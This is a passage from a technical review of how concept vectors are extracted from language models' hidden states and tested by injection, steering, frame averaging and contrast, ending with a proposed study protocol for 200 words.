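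Two experiments in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* test more than whether the model can name a concept. In one, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as Claude's reply, then asked in the next turn whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude called it an accident. When Lindsey also added a "bread" vector to the hidden states before that reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. This is hard to explain by the vector simply making Claude more likely to say "bread", because the question was about an earlier output.

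In the other experiment, Claude had to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The hidden states over the sentence aligned with the vector for aquariums, though less so when Claude was told not to think about them. Part of the vector seems to recur when the model processes the same concept in other text, which an injection alone can't show. This recurrence is close to what people mean by "the model's concept of aquariums".

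### What the vector would do without the subtraction

Let $m$ be the average over the baseline words and $v_c$ the vector that remains for concept $c$ after the subtraction, so that the raw hidden state is $h_c = m + v_c$. Adding the raw state with strength $\alpha$ adds

$$\alpha h_c = \alpha m + \alpha v_c$$

The first term is the same for every concept and is usually much longer than the second. For "Tell me about X", it is the model's typical state just before explaining a noun, so injecting it would push the model towards starting an explanation. For "The concept of X is", it would push the model towards the words that usually follow "is". Comparing the model with and without the injection would then show a large effect that has nothing to do with X.

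More strength would not solve the problem. Suppose that $m$ has length 10, $v_c$ has length 1, and the hidden state that receives them has length 10, all at right angles. The model rescales hidden states between layers, so what counts is the concept's share of the total length. With $\alpha = 4$, this share is

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{10^2 + 4^2}} \approx 0.37 \;\text{ with the subtraction,} \qquad \frac{4}{\sqrt{10^2 + 40^2 + 4^2}} \approx 0.10 \;\text{ without it.}$$

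With the subtraction, increasing $\alpha$ can bring the share arbitrarily close to 1. The shared part grows along with the concept part if nothing is subtracted, so the share never exceeds $1/\sqrt{101}$, which is also about 0.10.

Patching between two prompts with the same frame needs no subtraction. Replacing the state for mercy with the state for justice changes it by

$$h_{\text{justice}} - h_{\text{mercy}} = v_{\text{justice}} - v_{\text{mercy}}$$

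and $m$ cancels. If the receiving prompt has a different frame, the patch also brings in the old frame's shared part, which may disturb the model's output.

Subtraction does not remove features that distinguish a kind of word from the baseline list. The vectors in the Gemma experiment had an average cosine of 0.03 with one another, but the standard deviation of the cosines was 0.28, compared with about 0.014 for random directions in 5,376 dimensions. Some of this structure must be real similarity between concepts, such as two animals. But the direction along which the vectors varied most, which accounted for 18.4% of the variance, ran from concrete and factual subjects to abstract and uncertain ones.

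When the researchers steered Gemma along almost the same direction, its answers to ordinary prompts became more assertive and enthusiastic, and less cautious and philosophical. The vector for irony may therefore encode a hesitant manner of speaking as well as irony. This is plausible for a vector taken from the start of a reply, where the model's tone is set. A vector taken at "is" might similarly encode the style of a definition.

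### Detection without recognition

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with large open models and found that the models could detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept, so a report that something was injected doesn't have to involve the concept. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Similarly, the label "Trial 30" alone reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples. A researcher who tests the vector for "apple" therefore needs control runs with no injection and with vectors for other words.

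Even a vector that stands for no particular concept can trigger a detection. The Gemma study built artificial vectors along a line from the average vector of rarely detected concepts to the average vector of often detected ones, and slightly beyond. The detection rate rose steeply along this line and passed 50%.

Some apparent detections occur only because the injection makes the model more likely to answer "yes". *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B with vectors averaged over all the tokens of a prompt, minus a baseline of 50 words. After a correction for its usual preference for "no", the model seemed to detect up to 97.3% of injections. But the same injections pushed it just as strongly towards "yes" when it was asked whether people can breathe underwater without equipment.

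The model did better when asked which of ten sentences had received the injection, a task that a bias towards "yes" can't solve. It was right up to 88% of the time. There is also evidence that this bias doesn't explain every detection in Gemma. For 23.3% of pairs of often detected concepts, adding the difference A − B triggered a detection and so did adding B − A. If a single direction towards "yes" were responsible, at most one of the two should have worked. For judging whether a concept vector is faithful, though, this dispute matters less than whether the output is specific to the concept, which neither a "yes" nor a sentence number can show.

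### Vectors that cause behaviour and vectors that stay the same

A vector can have a strong and specific effect and still depend heavily on the frame. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) shows this for concepts that are relations between words, such as antonym, cause and effect, or singular and plural, rather than nouns such as "justice". Each prompt gives a few example pairs, such as "hot" and "cold", and then a word whose partner the model has to supply.

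They presented seven relations as open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions, and tested two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. From the last token of each prompt, they built two kinds of vector. Both are sums of the outputs of a few attention heads, and they differ in how the researchers chose the heads:

- *Function vectors* use the heads with the largest effect on the answer. To find them, the researchers spoiled the examples in a prompt, patched in one head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the right answer became.
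- *Concept vectors* use the heads whose outputs are most alike for prompts about the same relation, whatever the format. The researchers found these with RSA.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly at right angles when one came from open questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, those from the same type of question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90. Concept vectors grouped mainly by relation, though they still differed slightly by question format. The two methods also picked almost entirely different attention heads, sharing at most four of their top 20 in any model tested.

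The researchers added the vectors to prompts that mix two tasks, finding an antonym and translating into French. For one prompt ending in "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet" before a vector was added. The table shows the token whose probability rose most with each antonym vector, and the increase in percentage points.

| Where the antonym vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
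|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| Open questions in French | "su", apparently the start of "sucré", +31 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions makes the model start a multiple-choice answer. Across relations and models, function vectors had larger effects than concept vectors when the prompt matched the format of the prompts they came from. Concept vectors transferred more consistently across formats, but their effects were usually smaller. They did almost nothing in prompts without examples, so they seem able to strengthen a relation already in the prompt but not to introduce one.

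A vector can therefore steer a model well without being stable across prompt formats. A researcher who tries several ways of reading a vector and keeps the one that steers best may pick the one that contains the most information about the format. Some kinds of vector are less sensitive to format. The directions that Scherbakov and colleagues computed from hundreds of stories, for example, changed little between chat formats. Nobody appears to have measured where final-token vectors for nouns fall between these extremes. One could measure this by testing vectors from "The concept of X is" in prompts with quite different wording.

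### Why successful steering doesn't prove that a vector is faithful

If adding the vector from "The concept of justice is" makes a model write about justice, the vector might represent justice, or it might represent only a broader topic, such as law, from which the model infers the rest. The usual scoring can fail to distinguish these cases. In the Gemma experiment, the judge also accepted answers that named a closely related concept, so a vector for justice that made the model say "law" could have counted as a success.

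The vector might also make certain words more likely without affecting anything else the model does with the concept. Hahami and colleagues left naming out of their main tests for this reason. In the concept frame, these words include those that tend to follow "is", so steered text could sound like a definition of justice because the vector makes the opening words of such definitions more likely.

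More demanding tasks help to separate these possibilities. Under Harding's criterion, the output should change *in the expected way*. If the vector represents justice, adding it should affect answers that depend on justice but don't contain the word, and it should affect them differently from the vectors for fairness, mercy and law. Translation into Chinese is a test of this kind, because the word for "book" in the source prompt was German. A vector for a neighbouring concept, added with the same strength, is a better control than a random vector, which has no topic.

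The strength of the intervention also affects what a test can show. In the Gemma experiment, the vectors had an average length of about 4,700, and the researchers added them at four times their original length, at one layer and throughout the model's reply. A hidden state that contains this much of one concept may be unlike any that ordinary text produces. Success at high strength shows how the model responds to an exaggerated version of the vector, but the vector may have too little effect to matter at its normal strength.

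### Why failed steering doesn't prove that a vector is unfaithful

An intervention can fail because the experimenter chose the wrong layer, as happened when the patches at the word to be translated started too late in the network. The best layer also varies between models and tasks. Llama 3.1 8B was best at locating injections made in its first few layers, and did no better than chance on those made after layer 8. Claude and Gemma were best at reporting injected thoughts when the injection was about 60% to 67% of the way through the model.

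The right strength is just as hard to guess. In *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, an earlier study by Opiełka and colleagues, concept vectors worked best at ten times their original size, while function vectors needed no scaling. Testing both only at their original size would have underestimated the concept vectors.

The detection task can also miss a vector's effect. Gemma never reported an injected thought for "irony", but its answer called the experience "a philosophical joke". With "mirrors", it also denied detecting anything and then wrote about self-perception. Both vectors seem to have influenced the text, but they count as complete failures because the score is based on detection.

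The researchers also trained a single extra vector, used for every concept, to make Gemma better at reporting injections. On concepts held out of training, detection rose by about 75 percentage points and naming in the completed sentence by about 22. The concept vectors hadn't changed, so some of the earlier failures must have been due to how the model had learned to report on itself. Differences in reporting may also explain why results for abstract concepts differ between models. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 was best at noticing abstract concepts, whereas Gemma was best with concrete and distinctive ones such as garlic.

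Finally, a model can represent something correctly without using that representation. In the earlier study of analogies, Llama 3.1 sometimes gave a wrong answer even though its concept vector at the last token matched the right relation. Many of the attention heads that encoded the relation best also had low patching scores. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that such heads might detect a relation that other heads then use, or might belong to a backup route that the model rarely uses. If the second suggestion is right, the vector meets the standards for structure and stability but not the one for use.

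If adding the vector from "is" failed to steer the model, the failure would be more informative if another vector for the same concept succeeded in the same experiment. One could take the vector at the word "justice" in the same prompt, subtract its own baseline, and add it at the same layer and strength. If that vector steered the model and the one from "is" didn't, even after a search over layers and strengths, the problem would probably be the position the vector was read from.

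## Averaging over frames and other ways to build a concept vector

With only one frame, a researcher can't tell which parts of the vector represent justice in general and which are specific to its use in "The concept of justice is". To address this, researchers can average a concept's vectors over many frames or natural sentences, or drop the frame and contrast texts about the concept with texts about something else.

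### What averaging over frames removes

Suppose a researcher picks $K$ frames, centres the vectors within each frame, and averages each concept's centred vectors. In the notation of the four-part decomposition, the result is

$$\bar{h}_c = b_c + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{f} r_{f,c}$$

Here $b_c$ is what the concept contributes on average over all the frames that the researcher might have picked. Averaging leaves it alone. If the interactions $r_{f,c}$ in different frames are unrelated, they partly cancel, and their variance falls to $1/K$ of its original size. Let $C$ be the variance of the concept part and $I$ the variance of the interaction. The share of the average's variance that comes from the concept is its reliability:

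$$\text{reliability} = \frac{C}{C + I/K}$$

If $C$ and $I$ are equal, reliability is 0.50 for one frame and $8/9 \approx 0.89$ for eight. Further gains are slow, and reaching 0.95 takes 19 frames. If the interaction has three times the variance of the concept part, reliability is 0.25 for one frame and 0.73 for eight. Abstract words may need more frames than concrete ones, since Hu and colleagues found that changing the frame moves their representations in more varied directions.

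The same formula predicts the agreement between two averages built from separate sets of $K$ frames, so one can check it against data. The best available data are the story vectors of Scherbakov and colleagues. Two versions built from different sets of eight stories per side had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, which under the formula implies that the unwanted variance in a single story is about 9 to 12.5 times the concept variance. The formula then predicts a cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 for 128 stories per side, which matches the measured range, and about 0.98 for 500 stories, slightly below the measured 0.99.

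A classification test would not have revealed the instability. With eight stories per side, the vectors already ranked a new story about the concept above one about its opposite 81% to 93% of the time, even though their directions were still mostly noise.

### What averaging leaves in place

Averaging cancels only what differs from frame to frame. Eight definition-style sentences, such as "The concept of X is" and "By definition, X means", probably all push the vectors towards the way people define things. Suppose the interaction has a part with variance $S$ that all frames of one kind share, and a part with variance $E$ that is specific to each frame. If $C = 1$ and $S = E = 0.5$, the concept's share of the variance in an average over eight definition frames is

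$$\frac{C}{C + S + E/8} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.5 + 0.0625} = 0.64$$

Even an unlimited number of definition frames would raise this only to 0.67. Worse, the usual check would suggest that all is well. Two separate sets of eight definition frames would agree at

$$\frac{C + S}{C + S + E/8} = \frac{1.5}{1.5625} = 0.96$$

because they have the same bias. If the researcher instead uses eight frames of four kinds, two of each, and the biases of different kinds are unrelated, the concept's share rises to $1/(1 + 0.5/4 + 0.5/8) = 0.84$ with no extra computation.

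Comparing frames of different kinds also reveals the bias. In this example, two single frames agree at 0.75 if they are of the same kind and at 0.50 if they are of different kinds.

### Twenty-four carrier sentences

One recent set of frames follows this reasoning closely, although it was made for a different purpose. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) studies whether image models learn what written words mean, using vectors from text models for comparison. The researchers put 1,481 words and names and 80 nonsense words into 24 carrier sentences, including "The word is X.", "Spell X.", "Someone said X." and "A sign showing X." Each carrier had four variants, which differed in punctuation, tense or a function word. In each of three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding, they averaged each word's last-token vectors over all 96 sentences, then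 centred the averages over the whole list.

Every word was placed in the same carrier sentences. Choosing sentences to suit each word would have added the influence of other words that tend to occur near it. The carriers vary in grammar because any structure they all shared would remain in the average. The four variants of each carrier are nearly identical, so the 96 sentences probably count as little more than 24 in the reliability formula.

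In the two larger models, the ten nearest neighbours of a country's name included its capital in 97% to 98% of cases. Across all three models, a word's neighbours included its synonym in 69% to 74% of cases. They also included a word that differs by one letter, such as "touch" for "torch", in 21% to 26% of cases, compared with 0.6% by chance. Averaging therefore left some information about spelling in the vectors. This may be partly because many of the carriers are about the word as something that people write, read or say.

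We can't apply these scores to "The concept of X is" in an ordinary language model, because Qwen3-Embedding is trained to put a summary in the last token. The scores are also for the full average, so they don't show how much better it is than a single carrier.

### Averages over natural sentences

Averaging over sentences from a corpus is an older method. *Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* (Bommasani, Davis and Cardie, 2020) uses it to build a single fixed vector per word from models such as BERT and GPT-2. The paper samples sentences that contain the word, averages the vectors of the word's own tokens within each sentence, and then averages across sentences. It compares the cosines between words with people's similarity ratings in four datasets, which contain 2,005 words in total.

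The average did much better than a vector from the word on its own, and more sentences helped. In the 12-layer BERT, increasing the total from 10,000 sentences (about five per word) to a million (about 500 per word) raised the rank correlation with the ratings from 0.46 to 0.51 on SimLex-999 and from 0.30 to 0.39 on a dataset of verbs.

The best layer also moved later as the number of sentences grew. On SimLex-999, the 24-layer BERT did best at layer 1 with 100,000 sentences, at layer 6 with 500,000 and at layer 15 with a million. Bommasani and colleagues explain that representations in later layers vary more from one sentence to another (so $I$ is larger there) and therefore gain more from averaging. A layer that works well for an average over many contexts may thus be a poor choice for a single frame.

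These gains are clearest for BERT, where a word's vector can reflect the whole sentence. GPT-2 is decoder-only, and with 100,000 sentences both versions scored below Word2Vec on three of the four datasets.

Natural sentences add a lot of variation. According to *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, a single fixed vector explains on average less than 5% of the variance in a word's vectors across sentences in BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. If the concept part had exactly 5% of the variance, matching the reliability of 0.89 in the earlier example would take about 150 sentences. This is only a rough estimate, because that study measured explained variance differently. The variation between sentences may be one reason recent studies disagree about whether averaging over 50 sentences is better than using a single frame.

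Averaging over more sentences doesn't remove topics that regularly occur with a word, such as courts in sentences about justice. Centring doesn't remove them either, because other words occur with other topics. On some theories, a word's usual contexts are a large part of its meaning, so the presence of these topics in the vector is not a defect. But it makes it hard to distinguish how the model represents justice from what people happen to write near the word.

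Ambiguous words cause a related problem. Suppose 80% of the sentences with "bank" are about finance and 20% about rivers, and that the vectors for the two senses have length 1 and are at right angles. The average has a cosine of

$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.2^2}} \approx 0.97 \;\text{ with the financial sense} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{0.8^2 + 0.2^2}} \approx 0.24 \;\text{ with the river.}$$

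The sense that is more common in the corpus therefore dominates the vector. If the split were even, both cosines would be 0.71, and the vector would represent neither sense well.

### Hiding the word

*Distilling Semantic Concept Embeddings from Contrastively Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Li, Kteich and colleagues, 2023) builds on an earlier variant of this method that hides the concept word. The variant replaces the word in each sentence with BERT's mask token, takes the final-layer vector at the mask, and averages these vectors over sentences. The average reflects the information about the concept in the sentences and is less influenced by what the model has already learned about the word. These vectors did well at sorting concepts into categories but did worse than other methods on word similarity.

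The earlier work also filters out unhelpful sentences, such as "Mary had a little lamb", which is about a song and gives little information about lambs. The filter finds each vector's nearest neighbours among the masked vectors for all words. If every neighbour comes from the same word, the sentence probably expresses something peculiar to that word, and the filter discards it.

The remaining vectors still depend on things like punctuation, word position and grammatical role. Li and colleagues therefore trained BERT further, so that two masked vectors are similar when their sentences express the same property. For example, the vector for submarines in a sentence about hiding under the water should be similar to the vector for sharks in a sentence about living in deep canyons. The new vectors were considerably better at predicting the properties of concepts. But the extra training may have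 created some of their structure, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how the original model represents a concept.

In a decoder-only model, a masked position couldn't use the words after it. The nearest equivalent is Template Lens, which reads the token just before the model would name the concept.

### Contrasting texts

Another approach collects texts that express a concept and texts that don't, averages the hidden states for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) used this method to study trust in GPT-J 6B. They had GPT-4o write 100 one-line stories in which a software engineer called Katherine trusts her colleague Alice, and 100 that show the opposite. They averaged each set's hidden states over tokens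 and stories, subtracted one average from the other, and averaged the differences over all 28 layers. They built vectors the same way for other concepts that theories of trust connect with it.

All the stories concern the same two colleagues, so the names, the office and the story form should largely cancel out. A frame such as "The concept of trust is" doesn't control the subject matter in this way. The trust vector had a cosine of 0.92 with confidence, 0.85 with competence, −0.14 with benevolence and −0.85 with risk. Debnath and colleagues conclude that GPT-J doesn't connect trust with benevolence or risk the way some theories do.

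The choice of opposites may also have affected these numbers. The opposite of willingness came from stories about a colleague who is unwilling to help, and the opposite of benevolence came from stories about a colleague who causes harm out of spite. The benevolence vector therefore points away from spite as well as towards kindness, and a contrast with indifference might have given a different cosine. This doesn't explain the result for risk, where the opposite was someone unwilling to take a risk.

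The high cosines could come from a shared good-versus-bad component, since most of these contrasts probably set good conduct against bad. If every vector is the sum of this component, with length 3, and a concept-specific component of length 1 that is at right angles to everything else, any two vectors have a cosine of $9/10 = 0.9$. Confidence and competence could therefore look close to trust only because all three are good.

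A small example shows how much a concept vector depends on the choice of opposite. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, one for legal subject matter and one for goodness, with justice at (1, 1), injustice at (1, −1), mercy at (0, 1) and neutral text at (0, 0).

| Contrast | Resulting vector | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Justice minus neutral text | (1, 1) | Law and goodness |
| Justice minus injustice | (0, 2) | Goodness |
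| Justice minus mercy | (1, 0) | Law |

The last two vectors are at right angles, although a researcher could reasonably label either one "justice". Scherbakov and colleagues therefore hold that a direction belongs to a pair of concepts rather than to a single concept.

In *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026), a vector for positive minus negative sentiment in Gemma 2 2B had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts but only 0.16 on negative ones, because it suppresses negative sentiment. The paper describes an alternative that averages over both poles and subtracts neutral sentences. Applied to justice and injustice in the example above, this gives (1, 0), the legal subject matter they share.

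Many concepts, such as gravel, have no opposite. For these, researchers often subtract the average over the whole dataset, as *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) explains. With a fixed frame, this is the same as centring, so the centred vector for "The concept of justice is" already contrasts justice with the rest of the word list.

Subtracting the average over neutral text is another option, but it removes less. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 18 water-related words, such as "snow" and "boiling water", from 72 short scenes per word. From each word's vector, they subtracted the same average over scenes that don't mention water. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, the resulting vectors still had an average pairwise cosine of 0.71, presumably because they all involve water.

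To remove the rest, they subtracted the vectors from one another, for example "icy water" from "boiling water". The pattern of these differences had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the pattern for temperatures in degrees Celsius. When they shuffled which word went with which temperature, the correlation still averaged 0.31, because two differences that share a word resemble each other anyway. The 0.62 should therefore be compared with 0.31 rather than with zero.

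There is better evidence that models use contrast vectors than that they use vectors from a fixed frame. Scherbakov and colleagues steered three chat models with contrast vectors and had another model score the answers for presence of the concept, relevance and fluency. At the best layer and strength for each model, the average combined score was 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2. Writing the stories cost about 48 cents per pair of concepts, which is cheap but far more than running a five-token prompt.

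However, concept vectors that steer a model less well don't always show less structure. Of the three models that Cowley and colleagues tested, Qwen3 32B was the hardest to steer, but its vectors showed the same patterns about as fully as those from OLMo 3.1 32B.

### A protocol for 200 words

The following protocol is a proposal for a small study of the concept frame. It combines parts of the designs above, and nobody has tried it as a whole.

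Choose 100 abstract and 100 concrete words with similar frequencies and numbers of tokens. Use half of each group to make choices, such as which layer to read, and keep the other half for the reported results. Add 50 nonsense words of similar token length. Then run all 250 items through eight frames of four kinds:

| Kind | Frames |
|---|---|
| Definition | "The concept of X is"; "By definition, X means" |
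| Example | "A typical example of X is"; "One familiar case of X is" |
| Association | "The word X brings to mind"; "People often associate X with" |
| Category | "Broadly speaking, X is a kind of"; "We would classify X as a type of" |

Some of these frames will sound odd with some words, which is another reason to use several. The wording before X differs in every frame, because two frames with the same wording before X would have identical word-token vectors and seem to agree perfectly.

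This takes 2,000 short runs, each of which saves the word-token vector and the final-token vector at every layer. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is about half a billion numbers, or roughly one gigabyte at 16-bit precision. The steps below treat the two reading positions separately.

1. *Prepare the vectors.* Within each frame and layer, subtract the average over the 200 real words. Centre the nonsense words on their own average. Scale the vectors so that they have the same typical length in every frame, because otherwise frames with longer vectors would dominate the averages.

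2. *Choose a layer.* Collect human similarity ratings for a few hundred random pairs of words within each group. Pick the layer where the cosines, averaged over frames, best match the ratings for the first half of the words. Use only the other half from here on.

3. *Test identification.* Average each word's vectors over three kinds of frame and check whether its vector from the fourth kind is closer to that average than to any other word's. A single frame doesn't allow this test, because it gives only one vector per concept. Repeat it with the nonsense words, using equally many candidates. If they do as well as real words, spelling may be enough to pass.

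4. *Test structure.* Correlate the cosines with the human ratings, separately for abstract and concrete words. Shuffle the words many times to see what correlation chance would produce. Report the result for "The concept of X is" alone beside the result for the average over all eight frames.

5. *Test stability.* Correlate the similarities from one frame with those from another. Report pairs of frames of the same kind separately from pairs of different kinds, since a large gap between the two points to a shared bias. Do the same for the nonsense words, whose agreement can't come from learned meanings of those words. It also helps to report how similar the vectors for one concept are across frames and how similar different concepts are within a frame, as *Concept-Based Dictionary Learning for Inference-Time Safety in Vision Language Action Models* (2026) does for models that control robots.

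6. *Test use.* Take 20 words and a close neighbour for each, such as justice and mercy. While the model answers neutral requests, such as one for a short scene between two people, add the vector for the word at the chosen layer. In separate runs, add the neighbour's vector at the same length. Delete both words from the answers and ask judges which of the two concepts each answer is about. The vector passes if judges choose its own concept clearly more often than they do for answers written with the neighbour's vector. Set the strength beforehand on words from the first half.

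The last step is worth doing even if the vectors do well on all the others. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports directions in the outputs of attention heads that reliably pick out examples of a concept but make the model express that concept less when a researcher adds them.
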